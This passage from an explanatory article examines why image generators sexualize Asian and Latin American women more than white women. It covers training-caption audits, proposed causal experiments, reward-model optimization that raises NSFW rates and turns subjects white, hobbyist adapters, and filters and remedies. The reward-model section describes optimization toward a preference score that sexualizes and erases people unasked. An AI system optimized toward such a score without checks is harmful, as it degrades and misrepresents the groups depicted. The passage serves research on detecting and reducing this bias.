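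Girrbach and colleagues collected captions containing any of 63 words related to crime and checked which groups were overrepresented in the pictures. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as their share of the dataset would suggest, and Black people about one and a half times as often. East Asian and white people appeared less often than expected. The same method, used with a list of sexual words and counting only women, would show which groups' pictures have sexual captions more often than expected.

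They also looked for the topics most characteristic of each group. The measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(group and topic) ÷ (P(group) × P(topic))]

A topic is characteristic of a group when it appears with that group more often than chance would predict, even if the topic is rare overall. The most characteristic topics for East Asian women included anime and comics, Chinese culture, schools and languages, and pets and dolls. For white women, they included beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers and surfing. Pornography isn't among the summarized topics for any group of women.

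This result is weaker evidence against the training-data explanation than it first appears. The topics come from descriptions that another AI model wrote for each person, and that model may have described sexual pictures blandly. The result also leaves out the websites' own captions, which the explanation is about. And if pornography were common for several groups of women, it wouldn't be characteristic of any one of them.

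The anime result is consistent with the idea that Lensa's sexualized avatars of Asian women came partly from a link between Asian faces and anime. Part of the result could be circular, since the classifier may have labeled drawn characters as East Asian because they looked like anime. The link could help explain Lensa's avatars only if Stable Diffusion also learned it.

### Why did "a woman from Japan" score low?

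Pictures of "a woman from Japan" had one of the lowest sexualization scores in Ghosh and Caliskan's audit, even though Japanese pornography is plentiful and "Asian" is a standard category on pornography sites. This contradicts the simplest version of the explanation, that a generator sexualizes any group that appears in a lot of pornography.

The explanation could still hold if it depends on pornography's share of the images whose captions mention a country, rather than on the total amount. English captions that mention Japan also accompany a vast number of pictures of temples, food, trains and street fashion, so even a large amount of pornography could be a small share. Venezuela has far fewer tourists and exports less popular culture, so the same amount would make up a larger share of its images.

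The language of the captions may also matter. Stable Diffusion learned mainly from English captions, and much Japanese pornography is captioned in Japanese, which an English prompt wouldn't match. But "Venezuela", "Colombia" and "Latina" are spelled the same in Spanish and English, so a pornographic image with a Spanish caption that ended up in the English data would still strengthen the association between those words and pornography.

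The wording of the prompt could also have lowered the score. So could the filtering of version 2.1's training data and the likely prevalence of headshots, regardless of what the original captions contained.

With this many possible reasons for a mismatch, the explanation can fit almost any score, so Japan's score neither refutes nor supports it. A fairer test would make the prediction first. For each of the 27 countries in the audit, a researcher could take the English captions that mention a woman and the country or nationality, calculate what share of their pictures are sexual, and use those shares to predict the ranking. If the predicted rank were high for Venezuela and low for Japan, that would be good evidence for the explanation. If Japan's predicted rank were near the top, at least one of the five claims would be wrong for Japanese women.

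This test wouldn't require any training, but it should use the filtered data that version 2.1 was trained on, because filtering could have changed the ranking. LAION distributes links rather than images, and some links no longer work. Girrbach and colleagues could still get 91% of the LAION-400M pairs in September 2022.

This analysis would be harder to run on newer models. According to Doh and colleagues, the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium isn't public, but its developers removed near-duplicates and used some captions written by an AI model. An AI model might caption a photo "a woman with long black hair" where a website had captioned it "hot Asian babe". If so, the newer model may have learned a weaker link between racial labels and sexual pictures, even from the same photos.

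### What would prove causation

Correlations between captions and outputs can't settle the matter, because words that appear with pornography differ from other words in many ways. The direct test is to train the same model several times and change only the suspect material:

- **Original:** the full dataset, with nothing changed.
- **Relabeled:** the same pictures, but without the word "Asian" in the captions of sexual ones.
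- **Removed:** the dataset without those sexual pictures.
- **Control:** the dataset without an equal number of sexual pictures whose captions name no race.

Each model would then get the same prompts for Asian and white women. If the captions are responsible, relabeling should make pictures of "an Asian woman" less sexual, even though the training images contain the same nudity. If only removing pictures has this effect, the pictures themselves matter more than the captions. The control would show whether removing any sexual pictures has the same effect.

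Relabeling might also make pictures for the plain prompt "a woman" slightly more sexual, since the relabeled pictures would now be training examples for "woman". Researchers should check for this. The text encoder must also be trained on the changed data, or it could carry the old association into every version of the model.

Birhane's and Girrbach's audits searched, counted and labeled the data, but didn't retrain a generator in this way. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues still listed controlled tests of racial bias using rebalanced data as future work.

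Comparing released versions of Stable Diffusion is a poor way to isolate the effect of sexual training data. Version 2 was trained on less of it than version 1 but also used a different text encoder, so either change could explain a difference in how the two versions depict Asian women.

Training four versions of a full-sized generator would be expensive, and each version needs more than one run because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. A small model could show whether relabeling has an effect, though the size of the effect might differ in a larger one. A cheaper option is to train copies of an existing model further, with "Asian" attached to sexual pictures in one copy and to ordinary pictures in another. That would show that captions can create the association, but not that they did so in the models people complained about.

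## Filters, preference tuning and attempts to correct the pattern

What a generator draws depends on its training data and on later steps. Developers tune it toward pictures that people like and filter its output, and hobbyists retrain open models for their own purposes. Any of these steps could widen or narrow a racial gap, but most tests report only an overall rate or a comparison of women with men.

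### How a reward model steers the starting noise

A reward model scores a picture, usually together with its prompt, for quality or for how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to select training pictures, fine-tune generators and choose among several outputs. The reward model PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset that records which generated pictures anonymous users of a web app preferred.

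*Bias at the End of the Score* tests what happens when a program pushes pictures toward higher scores. The method, called ReNO, leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the random noise that a picture starts from. Its objective is:

best noise = the ε that maximizes R(G(ε, p), p)

Here p is the prompt, ε is the noise, G(ε, p) is the generated picture, and R is the reward model's score. The program generates a picture, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change, and repeats this for 100 rounds. An extra term keeps the noise similar to the kind the generator normally receives. If a slightly lower neckline scores slightly higher, small changes can add up to a very different outfit over the 100 rounds.

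Magid and colleagues tested this on three fast generators and compared each final image with its initial version. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The share of bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In the published examples, women lose clothing or end up in sexualized poses, although the prompts described everyday activities.

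PickScore probably learned this from the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users. Earlier research found child sexual abuse material in the Pick-a-Pic dataset, so at least some users wanted sexual pictures. If they tended to prefer the more revealing of two pictures of a woman, PickScore would have learned to give revealing pictures higher scores.

The prompts crossed six racial labels with two genders, but the paper reports the sexualization results by gender only. It therefore shows that using a preference score can make images of women more sexualized without any request, but not whether the effect is stronger for Asian women than for white women. Someone could check this by averaging the changes in the same pictures separately for each combination of race and gender. If the rate rose by 19 points for every group of women, all would be worse off, but the racial gap in points would stay the same.

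The experiment also tests only one use of reward models. Developers more often use the scores to fine-tune the generator itself, which might have a larger or smaller effect.

### Reward models that turn people white

In a second experiment, Magid and colleagues left race and gender out of the prompt. They first searched for noise that would give, say, an Asian female doctor from a prompt for "a doctor", then optimized it as before. To classify the people in the pictures, they used CLIP to compare them with photos of volunteers who had stated their own race and gender. These are the shares of non-white subjects who looked white afterwards:

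| Reward model | Non-white subjects who became white |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White subjects overwhelmingly stayed white. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the female subjects male.

The preference for white subjects seems to be in the scores. The starting noise took a 400-round search to find, so any disturbance might have returned the picture to the generator's usual white doctor. But when the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, Asian, Black and Latino subjects kept their apparent race more often. HPS and ImageReward also ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest in sets of pictures that differed mainly in race and gender, even for prompts with words like "dishonest".

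A developer who tuned a generator with HPS might mistake this kind of erasure for progress against sexualization, counting fewer sexualized Asian women only because the generator drew fewer Asian women. East Asian users in *Imagining the Far East* noticed a similar contrast between products, with DALL-E westernizing women the most and Stable Diffusion sexualizing them the most. An audit of a tuned model should therefore check whether the pictures still show the group named in the prompt.

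### Models that hobbyists retrain

Anyone can retrain an open model such as Stable Diffusion. The usual method, LoRA, produces a small add-on file called an adapter, which changes what the model draws. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making an adapter can take as few as 20 pictures and as little as 15 minutes. The researchers found almost 35,000 downloadable models of specific people, mostly on the sharing site Civitai. Of about 2,000 they checked by hand, 96% depicted women. They give no breakdown by race.

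Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined Civitai more broadly, using data on 40 million images and about 230,000 models. The share of new images that the site rated NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic also prompted the site's ten most popular full models with just "woman" or "man". The women in the resulting images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The official Stable Diffusion models showed a weaker form of the same bias.

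That test is relevant to ordinary users because "woman" isn't a sexual request. If a developer builds an app on one of these models because its pictures look good, customers may get nudity that neither they nor the developer asked for.

Race appears only in the adapters' labels. Two of the 30 most downloaded adapters, KoreanDollLikeness and Cute_girl_mix4, are tagged "asian", and each had at least 179,000 downloads by January 2025. None of the 30 has a tag for white, Black or Latina women. This could mean East Asian women are in special demand, or that creators tag adapters for white women simply as "woman", much as caption writers do.

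Neither adapter is tagged "sexy", though several others in the list are. The words "doll", "cute" and "girl" fit the stereotype of East Asian women as childlike, but a name doesn't show how an adapter changes the images. Generating the same portraits with and without the adapter would show its effect.

Sexual adapters exist for whole groups of people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found links to 1,451 sexual models on 4chan. About 60% of the models copied a specific person's likeness. The rest were for particular scenes or for people with certain characteristics, but the study doesn't report how many of those characteristics were racial.

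Adapters may also bring anime conventions into photorealistic pictures. Their creators mostly use automatic taggers to caption the training pictures. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the tagger for about 11,000 popular models, and more than 70% of these used the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexual tags. This could strengthen a link between East Asian faces and sexualized drawing styles, though nobody has tested it.

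### Nudity by country in an early Stable Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) ran the best test of a remedy broken down by nationality in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They first measured the uncorrected model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, by generating 100 pictures for each of 50 countries from prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body". A detector found exposed genitals in over 75% of the pictures for Japan, the highest share of any country, compared with an average of 35%. The word "Asian" also produced far more nudity than other geographic terms.

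This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 audit, in which Japan scored lowest and Latin American countries highest. In the "body" test, images for countries in Africa and the Americas had much less nudity than images for countries in Asia, Europe and Oceania. Because Europe was in the high-nudity group, the results don't divide neatly between white women and women of color.

The tests used different prompts and model versions. The word "body" is more likely to lead to nudity than "a front-facing photo", and the prompts didn't specify a woman. "Japanese" may also have more sexual associations than "from Japan". But the model version could matter most, because the developers of version 1.4 hadn't removed sexual pictures from its training data.

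Lensa's avatars also came from an early version, so this result could help explain Heikkilä's experience, although the app's hidden prompts may not have included "Japanese" or "Asian".

### Removing sexual pictures from the training data

Stability AI removed sexual pictures before it trained version 2.0. The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) repeats the "body" test on that version. It also tests both versions with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a method that steers pictures away from sexual content as the generator draws them. The average shares of nude pictures across countries were:

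| | Without SLD | With SLD |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 36% | 9% |
| Version 2.0 | 12% | 6% |

Removing the pictures seems to have cut nudity by two-thirds, although version 2.0 also had a different text encoder. The supplement gives no figure for Japan in version 2.0, so it is unclear whether the gap between countries also shrank.

A large gap can evidently remain even after a developer filters out adult content. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company used a less aggressive filter for version 2.1 because the first one had removed too many harmless pictures, but the new filter still removed adult content. Ghosh and Caliskan tested version 2.1 and found a score of 0.77 for Venezuelan women and 0.16 for British women.

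One possible reason is that a pornography filter lets swimsuits and lingerie through. Venezuela is famous for its beauty queens, so pageant photos may make up an unusually large share of the remaining pictures of Venezuelan women. Counting swimsuits by country in the filtered data would test this.

Filtering sexual pictures out of training data also removes pictures of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on filtered data sometimes drew fewer women than models trained on the full data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, the filter cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI then gave the remaining pictures of women more weight in training, which brought the frequency of both words to within about 1% of their unfiltered levels.

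For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the filter itself. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the filter had removed a disproportionate share of pictures of women, partly because sexual pictures online more often show women and perhaps also because the classifier was biased.

OpenAI's figures are about gender, but filtering could affect a racial group in the same way. Deleting every "Latina" picture in LAION-400M with explicit words in its caption or web address would remove 28% of the examples a model could use to learn the word.

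### Safe Latent Diffusion

SLD works while the generator is removing noise, and it needs no retraining. At each step, the generator makes one noise prediction without a prompt, one with the user's prompt, and one with a fixed text that lists unwanted things, including "sexual" and "nudity". It combines them like this:

new prediction = N + s × (P − N − safety term)

N is the prediction without a prompt, P is the prediction with the user's prompt, and s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The safety term points toward the unwanted content, so subtracting it moves the picture away from that content. The term is zero wherever the user's prompt isn't leading toward it, which is meant to leave harmless pictures mostly unchanged.

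With the second-strongest of four settings, nudity fell to 12.0% for Japan and 9.25% on average. Japan's rate went from at least 40 points above the average to less than three points above it, and from more than twice the average to about 1.3 times. This is the clearest evidence that a remedy can shrink a gap between nationalities as well as the overall rate.

Part of the gap remained, though. Countries whose images showed more nudity before the correction still tended to show more afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52. In an interview with Computer Vision News (2023), Patrick Schramowski said that for Asian women, the team had to move strongly away from the prompt to avoid nudity completely.

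The measure also misses much sexualized content, because Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals. They mention that a medium setting tended to replace nudity with something like a bikini, while stronger settings produced a dress. If Japanese women ended up in bikinis and American women in dresses, the measure would show no difference.

Ghosh and Caliskan informally tested SLD on the prompts that had produced sexualized images, and scores of 0.6 to 0.8 fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. They didn't publish new scores for countries that had scored low without SLD. However, Venezuela's score must have fallen by at least 0.27 and the UK's could have fallen by at most 0.16, so the difference between the two shrank. The ratio between them may have stayed the same or even grown. A score of 0.4 is still higher than any they published for a majority-white country without SLD.

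### Filters that blank the finished picture

An output filter changes what the user sees but not what the generator produces. It can reduce visible nudity and probably also the visible gap between groups, since it removes the most images from the groups that the generator sexualizes most. But those groups then appear less often in the results.

Stable Diffusion's filter blanked about 11% of Ghosh and Caliskan's pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. At that rate, a user who asks for four pictures has nearly a 40% chance of getting at least one black square. A company that requests 1,000 portraits for each country would get about 890 usable ones for each of these three and nearly 1,000 for a country whose pictures rarely trigger the filter. If the company then stopped requesting portraits that often fail, women from the three countries would disappear from its collection.

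Some of the blanked pictures may have been harmless, since *Safe Latent Diffusion* describes the filter's false-positive rate as high. But in the test of detectors on ordinary web photos, this filter made more errors on lighter skin than on darker skin, so skin-tone errors don't obviously explain the black squares for Venezuela.

A product could generate a new picture whenever the filter rejects one. At an 11% rejection rate, each accepted picture would take about 1.1 attempts on average, so keeping the group in the results would require little extra computation. Pictures just below the filter's threshold would still get through, so this would work best combined with a method that changes the generator.

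### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest version is a negative prompt, a list of things the picture shouldn't contain. Schramowski and colleagues compared this with SLD on real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. For prompts in the sexual category, 35% of the original pictures were inappropriate. A negative prompt reduced that to 12%, and SLD to 9% at the setting used in the country test. They didn't report results for negative prompting by country, so we know only that the overall rate fell. Negative prompting also tends to change the whole picture, including parts that were fine.

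Other systems rewrite the user's prompt. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) proposes one. A rewriter that acts only on suspicious wording would do little about unrequested sexualization, because a prompt like "a woman from Peru" contains nothing suspicious. Even among the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected for producing inappropriate images, only 1.5% contained toxic language.

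A developer could instead add "fully clothed, neutral pose" to every prompt that doesn't ask for something else. That would be cheap to test, group by group. Adding it only for Asian or Latin American women might close the gap faster, but the developer would have to keep a list of which groups need it, and the list could be wrong for the next model. (As the results for Japan suggest, it might have been wrong for the next version of Stable Diffusion.)

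### Balanced training

OpenAI's reweighting is the closest of these remedies to balanced training, but its published results concern gender. Schramowski and colleagues recommend studying balanced datasets but expect this to take a lot of manual work. No comparable figure exists on whether balancing narrows a racial gap in sexualization.

Training on equal numbers of pictures of each group wouldn't be enough to correct the pattern. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 pictures of Asian women, 3,000 of them sexual, and 10,000 of white women, 500 of them sexual. The sexual share is 30% for Asian women and 5% for white women. The developer could make the shares equal without deleting any pictures by giving each sexual picture of an Asian woman about one-eighth the weight of every other picture in training.

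The effect of balancing a model's training data may not last, because the developer can't stop people from retraining the model after its release. Wagner and Cetinic point out that better base datasets do little about adapters, which people train on their own pictures, most of them undisclosed.

### What should the training target be?

A developer who wants to train the pattern away has to choose a target. It could be equal rates of sexualized pictures across groups, a low rate for everyone, or pictures that match the prompt, and these targets can conflict.

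Suppose users send 1,000 prompts for Asian women and 1,000 for white women, and that 300 of the first set and 100 of the second ask for a sexual picture. (All the figures here are invented.) Three models handle them differently:

| Model | Sexual pictures of Asian women | Sexual pictures of white women | Prompts not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every prompt | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Equal rates | 100 | 100 | 200 |
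| Low rate for all | 14 | 9 | 423 |

The model that follows every prompt makes many more sexual pictures of Asian women than of white women, but only because users request more of them. The equal-rates model closes this gap by refusing 200 of the 300 sexual requests for Asian women and none of those for white women. The low-rate model refuses every sexual request but still makes sexual pictures from 14 of 700 ordinary prompts for Asian women (2%) and 9 of 900 for white women (1%). It makes the fewest sexual pictures of the three, but it is the only one that makes them when users didn't request them, which is the fault people complained about.

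Counting ordinary prompts separately removes most of this conflict, because a rate of zero would then be equal across groups, low, and consistent with the prompt. Real models won't reach zero, so the goals can still conflict. Suppose a generator sexualizes 20% of ordinary pictures of Asian women and 5% of those of white women. One fix brings the rates to 6% and 2%, and another brings both to 8%. A target of equal rates favors the second fix, even though it sexualizes both groups more often than the first fix does, and white women more often than the original generator did.

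A better target for ordinary prompts would be the lowest possible rate of sexualized images for the worst-affected group. That favors the first fix, and a developer couldn't meet it by sexualizing white women more often. Sexual requests need a separate rule. Whether or not a product allows them, it should treat the same request the same way for every group.

The program that measures "agreement with the prompt" may also be biased. Developers often use CLIP, which may associate "Asian" with pornography. If so, it could score a sexualized picture as a better match for "an Asian woman" than an ordinary portrait, and training for agreement would make the problem worse.

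The target must also rule out easy ways of meeting it. A model could lower its rate for Asian women by drawing them as white, producing black squares, or covering everyone up. Covering everyone up would reinforce the stereotype that the Pakistani focus groups objected to. A developer would therefore need to track how often the picture shows the group in the prompt and how often the filter blanks it, and have people from that group check whether the clothes look normal.
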